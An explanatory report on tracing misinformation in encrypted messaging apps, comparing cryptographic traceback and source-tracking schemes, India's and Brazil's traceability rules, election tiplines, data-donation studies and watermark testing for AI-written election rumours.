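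This is path traceback, which reveals everyone between the first sender and the person who reports. The tree version adds pointers in the other direction, from each message to its forwards. If A also sent the message to D, and D forwarded it to E, a report from C would reveal D and E too. Scheffler and Mayer describe a narrower version that would reveal D but not E, while the designers say the tree version uncovers the entire tree. The service could then count everyone who received the false message, which no forwarding label allows, and send them a correction.

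The calculations are fast. Tyagi and colleagues' prototype took less than 50 millionths of a second on the phone and less than 100 millionths on the server for each message in the trace. Storage is the bigger problem. They estimated that a service carrying a billion messages a day would need about 2 terabytes a month. At that rate, WhatsApp, which was carrying about 100 billion a day by 2020, would need about 200 terabytes a month. Tyagi and colleagues suggest keeping only recent records, which would make old rumours untraceable.

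Traceback could also expose people who did nothing wrong. In an example from Peale and colleagues, a journalist reports a piece of misinformation to the messaging service, which then learns who forwarded it to the journalist, possibly a confidential source.

### Source-tracking: naming only the first sender

Peale and colleagues' alternative reveals the first sender but nobody else in the chain. Each message carries a sealed label containing its author's identity, which only the company can open:

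1. When Chitra posts her translation, her phone sends the server the encrypted message and a commitment, a code that fixes the wording without revealing it.
2. The server encrypts Chitra's account name with its own secret key. It signs the encrypted name together with the commitment and attaches the result as a label.
3. Each recipient's phone checks that the label matches the message, and rejects the message if it doesn't.
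4. When someone forwards the message, their phone puts Chitra's label inside the new encrypted message. It also sends the server a commitment to an empty message, so that a forward looks the same as a new message.
5. If Dev reports the message, his phone sends the text and the label. The server checks them and decrypts Chitra's name.

The company can include the time of the original message in the label. It doesn't have to store anything for each message, and finding the source takes less than 60 microseconds however many times the message was forwarded.

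The faster version of the scheme reveals a little information. Its label never changes, so someone who receives the same text twice can tell whether both copies came from the same original message. An employee could send an identical document to several colleagues and later recognise whose copy had leaked. A second version changes the label's appearance with each forward, and the phone proves to the server that the new label is valid without revealing its contents. This version takes milliseconds instead of microseconds.

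In both versions, only the company can verify a report. If a report leaked, outsiders couldn't use it to prove that Chitra sent the message. This protects her, but it also means a court would largely have to trust the company's result.

#### Hecate: tracing when the service doesn't know the sender

Source-tracking relies on the server being able to identify who sends each message, which Signal's sealed sender feature prevents. *Hecate* (Issa, Alhaddad and Varia, 2022) works around this by having users collect tokens in advance from a moderator, who checks their identity. The sender's phone attaches a token to each new message. If a recipient reports the message, the moderator can use the token to identify the original source, even after several forwards.

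The sender and forwarders stay anonymous to the messaging server, and the tokens preserve some deniability. Boston University's *How is harmful content reported in end-to-end encrypted systems?* gives the example of a whistleblower who doesn't want the authorities to be able to prove that they contacted a journalist.

Hecate adds only about 0.2 milliseconds to sending and receiving a message, as measured in *Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). But Hecate gives the moderator a lot of power, because one report is enough to identify a sender. *Committee Moderation on Encrypted Messaging Platforms* (Pattison and Hopper, 2023) extends Hecate so that a group of moderators must agree before anyone learns the sender's identity.

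### Waiting for more complaints

Traceback, source-tracking and Hecate all let a single recipient reveal a message's first sender to the platform, even if that sender is a stranger. *Anonymous Complaint Aggregation for Secure Messaging* (Bell and Eskandarian, 2024) gives the example of a widely forwarded message with the time and place of a protest. Any recipient who dislikes the protest can report the message, and the platform then learns who wrote it.

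Threshold schemes reveal a message and its source only after a certain number of people complain. Liu, Roche and colleagues proposed an early one, FACTS, in *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging with the Fuzzy Anonymous Complaint Tally*. Users' phones update a shared tally on the server, but the count is approximate, so the system can occasionally expose the source of a message that too few people have reported.

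Bell and Eskandarian's scheme counts complaints exactly by splitting the work between two organisations. The messaging company receives the complaints in encrypted form, so it knows who is complaining but not about what. It shuffles and passes them to an outside moderator, who can count complaints about the same message but doesn't know who made them. A second complaint from the same person about the same message produces an identical tag, so the moderator can discard it. When the count reaches the threshold, the moderator proves this to the company, which can then open the report. The extra computing takes less than a millisecond per complaint.

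The threshold protects senders only if the company and the moderator don't secretly work together. A dishonest recipient can also bypass it by giving the tracing data directly to a company that is willing, or under orders, to use it. Bell and Eskandarian warn that a government could do this with a single phone. Someone with enough fake accounts could also reach the threshold without any genuine complaints.

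Copying and pasting can keep a widely reported text below the complaint threshold. Bell and Eskandarian's scheme counts complaints about one original message and its forwards, so each pasted copy gets its own count. If people pasted the same notice into ten groups and 15 members of each complained, there would be 150 complaints, but no copy would reach a threshold of 20.

Wang and colleagues add more checks. Their system traces a message only if enough recipients report it, a regulator has put it on a list of banned content, and an independent moderator agrees. Each report contains one share of a mathematical secret, similar to a point on a line. It takes two points to determine a line, and for a threshold of 20, the system uses a curve that takes 20 points to determine.

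A single honest participant is enough to prevent abuse, even if all the others collude. When the researchers added the system to Signal, the average delivery time rose from 77.9 to 80.4 milliseconds. Phones would also have to store an encoded copy of the banned list, which takes up 320 megabytes for 10 million entries. The main drawback for election rumours is that the regulator might update the list only once a week, and voting could be over by then.

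A third option is to trace only messages that have been forwarded many times. In *How to Trace Viral Content in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, Branco, Green and colleagues (2025) propose signatures that reveal the first sender after a long chain of forwards and keep everyone else anonymous. They proved that the signatures can't stay compact if anonymity ends at one forward and tracing begins at the next. A company might therefore guarantee anonymity for up to five forwards and tracing after 20, with no guarantee in between. Like the forwarding label, this method measures the length of a chain rather than the size of the audience, so it would miss a notice that Chitra sent directly to hundreds of groups.

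### Checking messages on the phone

A phone can check a message for known false claims after decrypting it. The app calculates the message's hash and compares it with a list of hashes supplied by fact-checkers. If it finds a match, it can warn the user without telling the messaging company.

An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single character, so Bilal's shortened notice wouldn't match Anita's. For pictures, companies use perceptual hashes, which stay the same or nearly the same after small edits but sometimes match unrelated images. Scheffler and Mayer report false positive rates between 3 in 100 million and 1 in 1,000. WhatsApp users were sharing about 4.5 billion images a day in 2017, so these rates would produce between about 135 and 4.5 million false matches a day.

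If the phone flags a message by mistake, a warning is a nuisance, but an automatic report would show the company a private message that it had no reason to see. Apple proposed a system in 2021 to report known child abuse images, and critics warned that governments would push to extend it to other material, such as political memes. Apple later dropped the plan. Users would also have had no easy way to check which images were on the list, because publishing it would have helped offenders avoid detection. That problem would be smaller for election rumours, since fact-checkers already publish their findings.

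On-device matching can find copies of a rumour that someone has already debunked, but it can't show who started it. An earlier scheme that Wang and colleagues tested combines matching with tracing, allowing a trace only if the message is on a banned list. It checks the list when the sender writes the message, so it can't trace a rumour that fact-checkers add to the list later. The scheme also adds about 13.5 milliseconds per message.

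### India's rule and Brazil's bill

Governments want tracing for much the same reason as the cryptographers who designed these systems. As Green explains in *Thinking about traceability*, the Indian authorities want to find the WhatsApp account that first sent a widely shared video or meme. In 2020, India joined the US, the UK, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand in calling for greater police access to encrypted communications.

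Under India's 2021 rules, a court or an authorised official can order a messaging service with at least five million registered users in the country to identify who first sent a message. They can do this only for certain serious offences that carry a prison sentence of at least five years, including those involving national security, public order, rape or child sexual abuse material. The authorities must use a less intrusive method if one would work, and the service doesn't have to hand over the contents of any message.

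These limits answer some of the privacy objections, but the rule fits the cryptographic schemes badly. An order might include only a screenshot or a piece of text. Source-tracking also needs the label stored on a recipient's phone, so the police would have to get a recipient to cooperate or seize a phone. To search by text alone, WhatsApp would need a record linking every message's hash to its sender. It could then check whether anyone had sent a particular sentence, including one that criticised the government.

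Under the rule, if a message started abroad, the first person to send it within India counts as the originator. Source-tracking would identify only the foreign account. Path traceback could find the first sender in India, but would expose the other people in the chain.

WhatsApp says experts have found that traceability breaks end-to-end encryption. *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2021) responds that Facebook already uses a form of traceability called message franking. Both are partly right. Franking and source-tracking keep unreported messages secret, so they don't break encryption in the narrow sense. But franking reveals only someone who sent the message directly to the person reporting it, while source-tracking can expose the original author when a stranger reports the message.

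Bell and Eskandarian side with the critics of the Indian and Brazilian policies, calling them roundabout ways to get past encryption. Green doubts that tracing would catch a criminal who takes even basic steps to hide. Wang and colleagues think tracing can be made much safer, but say it would still need clear laws and independent oversight. Scheffler and Mayer don't endorse any of the designs they reviewed.

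WhatsApp challenged India's rule in the Delhi High Court in May 2021. The case was still pending in April 2024, when WhatsApp's lawyer told the judges that the company would leave India if it had to break its encryption. The court may have decided the case since then, so the rule's status in late 2026 is unclear.

Brazil's Senate took a different approach in June 2020, when it passed a bill that would have made messaging services keep records for three months of who forwarded a message in bulk, if it reached at least 1,000 people. Since a service can't know in advance which messages will spread that far, it would have had to record all of them at first. The lower house postponed a vote on a later version in May 2023, and its speaker announced in April 2024 that a working group would write a new text. It is unclear whether a tracing requirement is still under discussion in late 2026.

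### Where a trace would stop

For each of these systems, the table shows which accounts WhatsApp could identify if it had adopted that system before Anita wrote her notice and Dev then reported the Hindi message.

| Method | Accounts identified |
|---|---|
| Message franking | The sixth forwarder |
| Path traceback | Chitra and all six forwarders |
| Tree traceback | Chitra and everyone her message reached through forwards |
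| Source-tracking or Hecate | Chitra |
| Threshold scheme | None at first, then Chitra if enough people complain |
| On-device matching with a private warning | None |

None of them would identify Bilal or Anita, because each pasted version starts a new chain. A report from the second group would lead to Bilal, and only a report from the first group would lead to Anita. The company would have three messages with three different first senders and nothing in the tracing data to connect them.

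Better cryptography can't trace a message back past a rewrite, because the link between the two versions exists only in the memory of the person who rewrote the text, or in another app. A system that treated similar messages as one chain would have to compare their meanings, and it might identify the wrong person as the first sender when two people wrote about the same rumour independently.

This makes it risky to punish someone on the basis of a trace. Chitra may have believed the notice and translated it to help her neighbours, but under a rule like India's she could count as its "first originator". Anita could avoid being traced by getting someone else to post the notice. Even if a trace led to her account, someone else might have been using her phone.

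A trace also can't show whether a chatbot wrote the message, with one possible exception. If WhatsApp extended source-tracking to chats with Meta AI and Anita forwarded one of its answers, the label could name Meta AI as the first sender. If she copied and pasted the answer instead, the label would name her.

If a trace did reach Anita, investigators could still ask AI companies whether she had an account and, with the right legal order, whether any surviving conversation contained the notice.

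## What do election tiplines reveal?

An election tipline groups messages by what they claim, so it can connect versions of a message that cryptographic tracing treats as unrelated. If one person in each of the three groups sent in the polling-hours notice, a fact-checker could compare Anita's, Bilal's and Chitra's versions. The fact-checker still wouldn't know who passed the text to whom, or how many people saw it. But one of the copies might contain the chatbot's original wording, which a test for AI writing needs.

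### From a forward to a reply

A tipline is an ordinary recipient, so it can read what people send it without weakening anyone's encryption. Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, describe how the Indian ones work. If Dev used one, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Dev forwards the Hindi message to the fact-checker's WhatsApp number. The tipline receives the words, the time, his account and the "Forwarded many times" label.
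2. Software compares the message with claims that the fact-checkers have already investigated.
3. If it finds a match, it sends Dev the existing fact-check at once.
4. If not, the message joins a queue. A fact-checker decides whether it makes a claim that evidence could settle, then looks for the evidence, in this case by asking the election office.
5. The fact-checker publishes the result, and the tipline sends it to Dev.

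People also send tiplines many messages that nobody can fact-check, such as adverts, reminders about earlier messages and questions like "what is the capital of India".

### How claim matching groups different wordings

Most people forward a rumour unchanged, but some reword or translate it, and a search for identical text would miss their versions. Claim matching finds them by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

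similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 if the messages are unrelated.

*Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to messages from India's 2019 general election. Its model was trained on English and six Indian languages to give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. For each new message, the software found the most similar earlier one. If the similarity was at least 0.9, the new message joined that message's cluster. Otherwise, it started a new cluster.

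A message therefore has to resemble only one member of a cluster to join it. Suppose Bilal's version scores 0.93 against Anita's, and Chitra's translation scores 0.91 against Bilal's but only 0.86 against Anita's. All three end up in one cluster, but only if somebody sent in Bilal's. The same rule can also group messages that are much less alike, because two messages that each score 0.9 against a third can score as little as 0.62 against each other.

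In an earlier evaluation, the 0.9 threshold gave an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of proposed matches that are correct with the share of true matches that the software finds. English and Hindi averaged 0.85, so scores were lower on average in the other languages.

The 2019 tipline received 37,823 different texts, which the software sorted into 20,856 clusters. A journalist looked at three messages from each of the 559 clusters that had at least five different wordings. In 98% of these clusters, all three messages made the same claim. This shows that the clusters rarely mixed claims, but not how many versions of a claim ended up in separate clusters. The software split at least one rumour into two clusters, the claim that three blue ticks on a WhatsApp message meant the government had seen it.

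Of the 257 clusters with a checkable claim, 54 contained messages in two to six languages. Translations like Chitra's are therefore a normal part of how election rumours spread in India, and claim matching can find at least some of them.

A cluster doesn't show which version came first, or even that one came from another. Matching by meaning can also miss a small change that matters. A correct notice that polls close at 6 pm and a false one that says 4 pm might score well above 0.9 for similarity, and a tipline that replied automatically could then send the wrong verdict.

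### India's 2019 election: how much did the tipline catch?

The tipline was part of Checkpoint, a research project led by the Indian organisation PROTO with technical help from WhatsApp. Between March and June 2019, it received 157,995 messages, of which 82,676 were unique: 37,823 texts, 34,655 images and 10,198 links.

To see how well the tipline submissions covered what was circulating, Kazemi and colleagues compared them with messages from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics over the same four months. The groups produced 668,829 texts and about 1.3 million images.

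| | Images | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Items shared over 100 times in the public groups that also reached the tipline | 67% | 23% |
| Tipline clusters that matched something in the public groups | 25% | 93% (of the 257 clusters with checkable claims) |
| Public-group shares that came after the tipline had the item | 38.9% | 32% |

The tipline captured 67% of popular images but only 23% of popular texts. The figure for texts was still about twice that of published fact-checks, as only 12 of 119 popular text clusters (10%) matched a claim or tweet that Indian fact-checkers had covered. Both tipline percentages are shares of everything popular, including messages nobody had reason to doubt, so they don't measure how much misinformation the tipline caught.

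Three-quarters of the tipline's image clusters had no match in the public groups. Kazemi and colleagues take this as a sign that the tipline also picks up content from small groups and private chats, which outside researchers otherwise rarely see. The 93% figure for texts is not directly comparable because it covers only claims that the tipline had received in at least five wordings, which were probably widespread.

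#### Did the tipline get there first?

About half of the images that appeared in both the tipline and the public groups reached the tipline first. Among the 10% of images that people shared most in those groups, around 80% did. Popular texts and links showed a similar pattern.

"First" here means before the image appeared in the sampled groups. An image could have circulated in family chats for a week before anyone sent it to the tipline, so the submission time shows only that the image existed by then.

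The 80% figure is also hard to reconcile with the bottom row of the table. If most of the popular images reached the tipline first, we would expect most of the shares to come afterwards, but only 38.9% did. A few very popular images that reached the groups first could explain the gap. The tipline's head start is therefore clearer in the count of popular images than in the count of shares.

On average, half of the submissions in a claim's cluster arrived within 5 hours of the first, and 90% arrived within 128 hours, or a little over five days.

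The 257 clusters with checkable claims contained 9,604 submissions but only 2,536 different wordings, so about 74% of the submissions were exact duplicates. If a chatbot had watermarked one of these messages, many copies would have kept the watermark. More than 40% of the images were pictures of newspapers or other images with text. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer keeps the words, but a tipline has to convert it to text before testing for a watermark, and each misread word weakens the signal.

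The largest election cluster resembled Anita's notice. It told voters missing from the electoral roll to ask for a "challenge vote", and those who found that someone had already voted in their name to ask for a "tender vote". The tipline received it 2,121 times, in 213 wordings and five languages.

This is the best published evidence on what a tipline catches, though three of the five researchers worked at Meedan, the non-profit whose software ran the tipline. It also covers only one big election, held before chatbots were in common use.

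### Later tiplines in India and Indonesia

Shahi and Hale studied a later set of Indian tiplines, run by the six fact-checking organisations in the Ekta consortium. The data came from March to May 2021, when four states and one union territory held elections during the second wave of COVID-19. The final sample was 580 unique text claims from 451 users. Of these claims, 271 were in English, 199 in Hindi and 110 in Telugu.

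Only 143 of the claims were about the election, while 215 were about COVID-19. Fact-checkers rated 105 claims false, 33 partially false and 58 true. They did not rate the accuracy of the other 384, about two-thirds of the total, usually because the message was out of scope or contained too little information. A message's presence in a tipline's archive therefore often shows only that someone wondered about it.

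Fact-checks appeared an average of 2.92 days after the first submission, which could be too late to correct a notice about polling hours. If claims in 2021 arrived as quickly as in 2019, more than half of the people who asked about a new rumour did so before a fact-check was available.

The Indonesian figures are more recent but less detailed. Meedan's *Indonesia election 2024* reports that four tiplines received 14,809 submissions between October 2023 and February 2024, on subjects including health, religion and banking. The most common election-related question, about a minister's announcement of money for young people to set up market stalls, came in just over 60 times, or about 0.4% of all submissions. Other clusters of messages contained claims that the government was monitoring phones or that a vote for the incumbent government would put Indonesia under Chinese control.

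### The Deepfakes Analysis Unit takes audio and video only

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, set up by an alliance of Indian fact-checkers, opened a WhatsApp tipline for AI-generated content on 25 March 2024, according to ThePrint. The tipline accepts audio and video that people suspect are AI-generated, but not text or still images, so Dev couldn't use it for his message.

After the 2024 general election, the Unit's head wrote in *Year of elections* (Raina, 2024) that the tipline had received "hundreds" of unique files, mostly videos. The Unit's staff run each suspicious file through several detection tools. If at least three indicate AI manipulation, the Unit sends the file to forensic experts, then publishes a report and sends it to the person who submitted the file.

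Fully fabricated videos were less common than Raina's team might have feared. More often, people had added a synthetic voice to real footage or to a crude edit made without AI. Synthetic voices were harder to detect than synthetic visuals, especially under music or background noise.

Requiring three tools to agree is a sensible way to reduce false alarms. If the Unit used five tools that each wrongly flagged 5% of real recordings, and their errors were independent, at least three would flag only about 1 real recording in 860. In practice the errors probably overlap, since a noisy recording can confuse several tools at once. *What is the DAU* (2026), by Tattle, an Indian group that has prepared the Unit's data for public release, lists contradictory results from the tools among the main difficulties.

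The Unit has also shown that a submission can lead back to the person who made the content. When it reported synthetic voices to ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice-generation software, ElevenLabs banned a series of users. A tipline that receives text could similarly report it to a chatbot company, but identifying the user would depend on the company still having a readable record of the conversation and being willing to search for it.

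### What the 2025 and 2026 figures count

Fact-checkers have published many figures on AI-generated content since then, but most don't count tipline submissions. In India, 219 of the 1,067 fact-checks that BOOM published in 2025 (20.5%) concerned AI-generated content, up from 8.35%, according to *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026). Alt News, another Indian fact-checker, covered 39 AI-generated videos or images that year, ten of which involved political parties. Both figures depend on what editors chose to investigate.

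Brazil's tiplines date back to at least 2018, when the Comprova project collected about 100,000 WhatsApp messages during the election. In *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil*, Burgos describes the most typical message as a real picture of ballot boxes taken out of context to allege fraud, a kind of misinformation that doesn't require AI.

The best-known count of AI-made posts about Brazil's October 2026 election came from the fact-checking agency Lupa. It found 1,423 between 16 August and the eve of the runoff on 25 October, 54% of them unlabelled, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). Earlier in October, 554 of the 920 items Lupa had analysed were deepfakes, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026). Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está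 influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) reports that many of the campaign's deepfakes falsely showed public figures endorsing candidates.

These post counts don't show how many of the messages people sent to tiplines came from a chatbot. Messaging apps mattered in the campaign. The Brazilian Senate's fact-checking service receives most of its requests through WhatsApp, according to Senado Notícias' *Senado Verifica reforça combate à desinformação nas eleições de 2026* (2026). Caniato (2026), in *Como o WhatsApp se tornou a linha central de transmissão*, cites a Lupa report that WhatsApp helps spread rumours from other networks and is harder to trace.

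AI-written text is also easier to overlook than a deepfake. To debunk a fake video, a fact-checker has to work out how it was fabricated, but they can debunk a false claim about polling hours without asking whether a chatbot wrote it. The claim would then appear in the statistics as an ordinary text rumour.

### Why submissions don't measure an audience

A tipline receives submissions only from people who know it exists, doubt a message and bother to send it in. Each of these conditions biases the sample of messages it collects.

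The messages a tipline receives depend first on how it was publicised. PROTO advertised the 2019 tipline most heavily in Hindi and English, and those two languages made up 82% of the messages with checkable claims. Malayalam accounted for 6%, and Marathi, Telugu and Tamil for about 2% each. The 2021 elections were in places where many people speak Assamese, Bengali, Malayalam or Tamil, yet none of these languages had the 100 fact-checked claims needed for inclusion in the study, so a rumour in Assamese could have spread throughout Assam and left almost no trace in the data.

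A few users also send many of the claims. In 2021, 13% of users (59 of 451) sent a third of the claims in the sample (189 of 580). No user had claims fact-checked by more than one organisation, which suggests that each tipline has its own audience. Anita's original could be in one organisation's archive and Chitra's translation in another's, and nobody would be able to compare them.

Tipline submissions also depend on what people find suspicious. The coordinator of the Indonesian coalition told Meedan that hate speech against Rohingya refugees was circulating during the election but didn't appear among the submissions. People who agree with a message have little reason to have it checked. A fluent, official-sounding notice written by a chatbot might go unreported for a similar reason, though nobody has tested that.

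A campaign could also try to manipulate a tipline by flooding it with messages. Kazemi and colleagues suggest defending against this with menus and limits on requests per user.

The number of submissions is therefore a poor guide to how far something spread. Suppose one rumour reaches 100,000 people and sounds so plausible that only 1 in 10,000 sends it in. Another reaches 5,000 people and looks odd enough that 1 in 100 does. The tipline gets 10 copies of the first and 50 of the second, although the first had 20 times the audience. Estimating the audience requires other data, such as messages that a sample of users donate from their own chats.

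### What a tipline would need to test for AI writing

A tipline can't fix these biases by testing its messages, but it could learn more about where individual messages came from if it had four things.

#### Early copies, kept exactly as they arrived

The tipline should test the version closest to the original, and claim matching can help find it. For the polling-hours notice, the tipline should test Anita's English text from the first group rather than Dev's Hindi message.

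This works only if the archive keeps the raw text. To compare claims, Shahi and Hale removed numbers, links, emojis and common words, then translated everything into English. Those steps are reasonable for studying topics but would ruin a watermark test, which needs every token in its original order. The tipline should also separate the message from anything the user added, such as "Sir, is this true?"

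Testing every version would be a mistake. The "challenge vote" cluster had 213 wordings. At a 1% false positive rate, the chance that at least one would match by accident is about 88% if the results are independent. The wordings overlap, so the results wouldn't be fully independent, but the risk would still be high. Fixing a rule in advance, such as testing only the earliest copy of at least 200 tokens, is safer.

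#### Enough text

It isn't clear how many submissions are that long. Shahi and Hale report that claims average 150 words and election claims average 198. In English, 198 words is around 260 tokens, the length of Anita's notice, which would be encouraging.

But the averages may be too high. The sample claims in the paper are all under 100 words, and it gives a "word count" of 5,433 for the 271 English claims, only about 20 each. That could be a count of distinct words, or of the words left after cleaning. Or the averages may actually be in characters, in which case most claims would be far too short for a watermark test. Any tipline can check this by counting the tokens in its own archive.

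#### Access to several providers' detectors

Even if every company approved the tipline's application, each extra detector would raise the risk of a false alarm. To keep the overall false positive rate near 1% with six detectors, each would need a rate of about 0.17%.

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit's three-tool rule wouldn't work here. It suits tools that all look for the same thing, but each watermark detector recognises only its own company's key. If Claude wrote the notice, Anthropic's detector should find a match and the others shouldn't, so requiring three matches would reject the correct result.

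Ekta's users knew that the fact-checkers and non-commercial researchers would use their messages, but sending a message to an AI company is a different use. Before doing so, the tipline should tell people and remove names and phone numbers, even if this removes a few tokens that could help trace the text.

#### A rule for reporting uncertain results

The tipline should report whether the claim is true separately from who or what wrote it. An election office may use a chatbot to write a correct notice, and Dev needs the right closing time before he needs to know about a watermark. For origin, it could agree on its wording before the election:

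| Result | What to tell the user |
|---|---|
| One company's watermark in an early, long copy | That company's AI probably wrote or reworded this text. The source of the claim is unknown. |
| A watermark only in a translated copy | AI probably translated this version. Who wrote the original is unknown. |
| Watermarks from two companies | Inconclusive, unless different passages carry the two marks. |
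| No watermark in a long copy | The test found no watermark from the companies checked. AI may still have written the text. |
| Fewer than 200 tokens | There is not enough text to test. |
| A flag from a style-based detector alone | Nothing about AI. Keep the result as an internal lead. |

The first row still needs caution, because when few submissions carry a watermark, false matches can outnumber real ones.

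Tiplines can already measure that risk by running a detector on the 2019 archive. People almost certainly wrote nearly all of its 37,823 texts, which predate ChatGPT by more than three years. If the detector flagged 1% of them, it would raise about 378 false alarms, enough to show which languages and kinds of message cause the most errors. PROTO or Meedan could run this test before the next election, if the terms under which people submitted their messages allow it.

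## How much AI-generated content circulates in encrypted chats?

In the largest study so far, about 1.1% of the images in WhatsApp groups in one Indian state were AI-generated around the time of the 2024 election. No known study has measured how much AI-written text circulates in any encrypted messaging app. Tiplines can't provide a reliable estimate because people send them only the messages they doubt, so researchers have to sample ordinary chats. They can join groups open to anyone or ask people to share messages from their own chats, which is called data donation.

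### Joining public groups

A researcher can join a public WhatsApp group through its invitation link and save everything members post. Political parties in India have created thousands of these groups, and more than one in six Indian WhatsApp users belonged to one in 2018, according to *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021).

In *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, Garimella and Eckles (2020) collected images from thousands of political chat groups before India's 2019 election. Journalists helped label a sample, and around 13% of the images were known misinformation. Most of the misinformation consisted of pictures taken out of context, edited photographs or memes. People made it without image generators, which weren't yet in common use.

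Public groups are a skewed sample because their organisers want an audience and their members tend to care about politics. Researchers also can't tell how much of a party's network they have found. During the 2024 campaign, Rest of World reporters joined five WhatsApp "communities" (groups of groups) affiliated with the BJP, India's ruling party. Kiran Garimella, a researcher at Rutgers University, told the reporters that only the groups' creators know how far the network extends.

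Researchers can collect far more from Telegram, but most of it isn't private conversation. *TeraGram* (2026), a very large Telegram dataset, consists mainly of channels where only administrators can post. Telegram doesn't end-to-end encrypt these channels, which work more like public broadcasts than like Dev's chats.

### How data donation works

Data donation can reach private groups because a member lets the researchers in. Garimella and Chauchard (2024), in *WhatsApp Explorer*, describe the tool and the procedure they use in India and Brazil:

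1. A fieldworker visits a potential donor, explains the study and hands over a flyer with the researchers' names, a hotline number and instructions for leaving the study.
2. If the donor agrees, they scan a QR code with WhatsApp, as they would to use the app on a computer. The fieldworker never handles the donor's phone.
3. The tool lists the donor's groups and preselects those with at least four members and at least 15 messages in the past two weeks. The donor can deselect any of them but can't add one-to-one chats or smaller groups.
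4. The tool copies up to two months of past messages and, if the donor agrees, collects new ones for two more months. It then disconnects.
5. Software replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses before storing the text, and blurs faces and car number plates in most pictures.
6. The donor answers a short survey and later receives a reward, such as phone credit.

Consent is the weak point of data donation, because donors can't consent for the other people in a chat. The median donated group in the Indian pilot had 104 members, so one person's agreement typically gave access to the messages of about a hundred others. The tool also collects the donor's address book and the identities of people they have chatted with, though it anonymises both. *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* (2024) includes a survey of WhatsApp users on whether a contact should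 get their permission before donating a shared chat.

Garimella and Chauchard rely on anonymisation rather than asking every member for consent, which could be impractical or distort the research. After software anonymises the data, trained staff check it again and remove places, identification numbers and other clues to people's identities. Pictures that appear in at least five groups can stay unblurred if they contain no personal data. The researchers acknowledge that no anonymisation is perfect, and that they would have to justify the work partly as research in the public interest, for which EU data protection law makes some allowance.

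These protections would complicate a watermark test, which would have to run before the software changed any words.

#### Who agrees to donate?

When the team approached randomly selected people in one district of Uttar Pradesh, a state in northern India, the share who donated never rose above 15%. More than half of those approached couldn't take part because they had no smartphone, had no mobile data at the time or hardly used WhatsApp. Young men donated at almost three times the overall rate.

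The team then tried quota sampling, hiring many fieldworkers in different places and having each recruit a few donors from a prescribed mix of backgrounds. In one Uttar Pradesh district, 379 people donated data from 1,094 chat groups. Quota sampling cost much less and produced a more varied sample, but the sample was still not random.

Even willing donors share only a small part of their chats. The Indian donors averaged about 16 groups and 140 one-to-one conversations, and only about three of the groups met the criteria. Those three make up roughly 2% of a donor's chats, though large groups account for a bigger share of the messages than of the chats. If Dev received the polling notice in a one-to-one chat, his donation would not include it.

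### What the Uttar Pradesh studies found

The 1.1% estimate comes from *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections* (Chauchard and Garimella, 2026). Media researcher Fabio Giglietto gives the paper's main figures in his online notes. Between March and July 2024, 3,547 people across nine districts of Uttar Pradesh donated data from about 6,500 groups, containing 5.5 million messages and 2.1 million images.

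The study was the third in a series. In the first, described in *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella examined posts from 2023 that WhatsApp had labelled "Forwarded many times". The second appeared as a comment in *Nature* in 2024, and Tech Policy Press' *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* reports its result.

| Stage | Donors | What the researchers examined | AI-generated |
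|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2023 | About 400 | More than 2,000 viral items of all kinds | Fewer than 12 |
| *Nature* comment, 2024 | About 500 | 1,858 viral messages | 1% |
| March–July 2024 | 3,547 | A random tenth of 2.1 million images | 0.7% found, about 1.1% after correction |

The third stage was a big improvement because it sampled images at random instead of looking only at viral items. AI images were less likely than others to get the "Forwarded many times" label, so a sample of viral posts can understate how common AI images are.

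#### How the researchers classified the images

The roughly 210,000 images were too many to check by hand. Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model, made a first selection, which OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked. Experts reviewed the remaining 3,158 images. The 0.7% figure implies that they confirmed nearly 1,500, or about half.

The filters also missed some AI images. To estimate how many, Chauchard and Garimella tested Gemma on images whose origin was known and checked a sample of those it had discarded. The correction is a simple division:

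true share ≈ detected share / share of AI images caught

Going from 0.7% to 1.1% implies that the process caught about 64% of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 1.8%.

The result depends on which image generators people used. Gemma detected 98% of test images from Stable Diffusion XL but only 49% of those from FLUX.1, whose pictures look more like photographs. If every AI image in the groups had been as hard to detect as FLUX.1's, the corrected figure would have been about 1.4%. Giglietto describes the 1.1% estimate as a lower bound, which seems right because GPT-4o and the experts could also have mistaken some AI images for real ones.

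#### What the images showed

About two-thirds of the AI images were "phatic", meaning they served to keep up social contact, as a greeting or a blessing does. Another 23% were art or entertainment. Only 3.7% were explicitly political and about 1% were hate speech. Misinformation was rare and mostly consisted of false health claims and idealised pictures of infrastructure.

Explicitly political AI images therefore made up about 1 in 2,500 images in the groups. Of the few that were partisan, 84% favoured the BJP. Chauchard and Garimella argue that campaigns had little reason to use AI because ordinary editing was cheaper and more persuasive, and many people distrusted the glossy look of AI images.

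### Why the figure doesn't apply to text, or to 2026

The 1.1% figure can't be used to estimate the share of text that is AI-generated, because people use image generators and chatbots for different things. An image generator is an obvious tool for making a morning greeting with a picture of a god, while a chatbot is more useful for drafting a notice, translating a rumour or polishing an appeal for money. Text made up around half of all messages in the Indian and Brazilian pilots, so even a small AI-generated share would amount to many messages.

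AI-written text is also harder to recognise by eye. Garimella's reviewers found none among the viral items from 2023. He suggests that either AI writing in Hindi was still at an early stage or the reviewers couldn't tell it from human writing.

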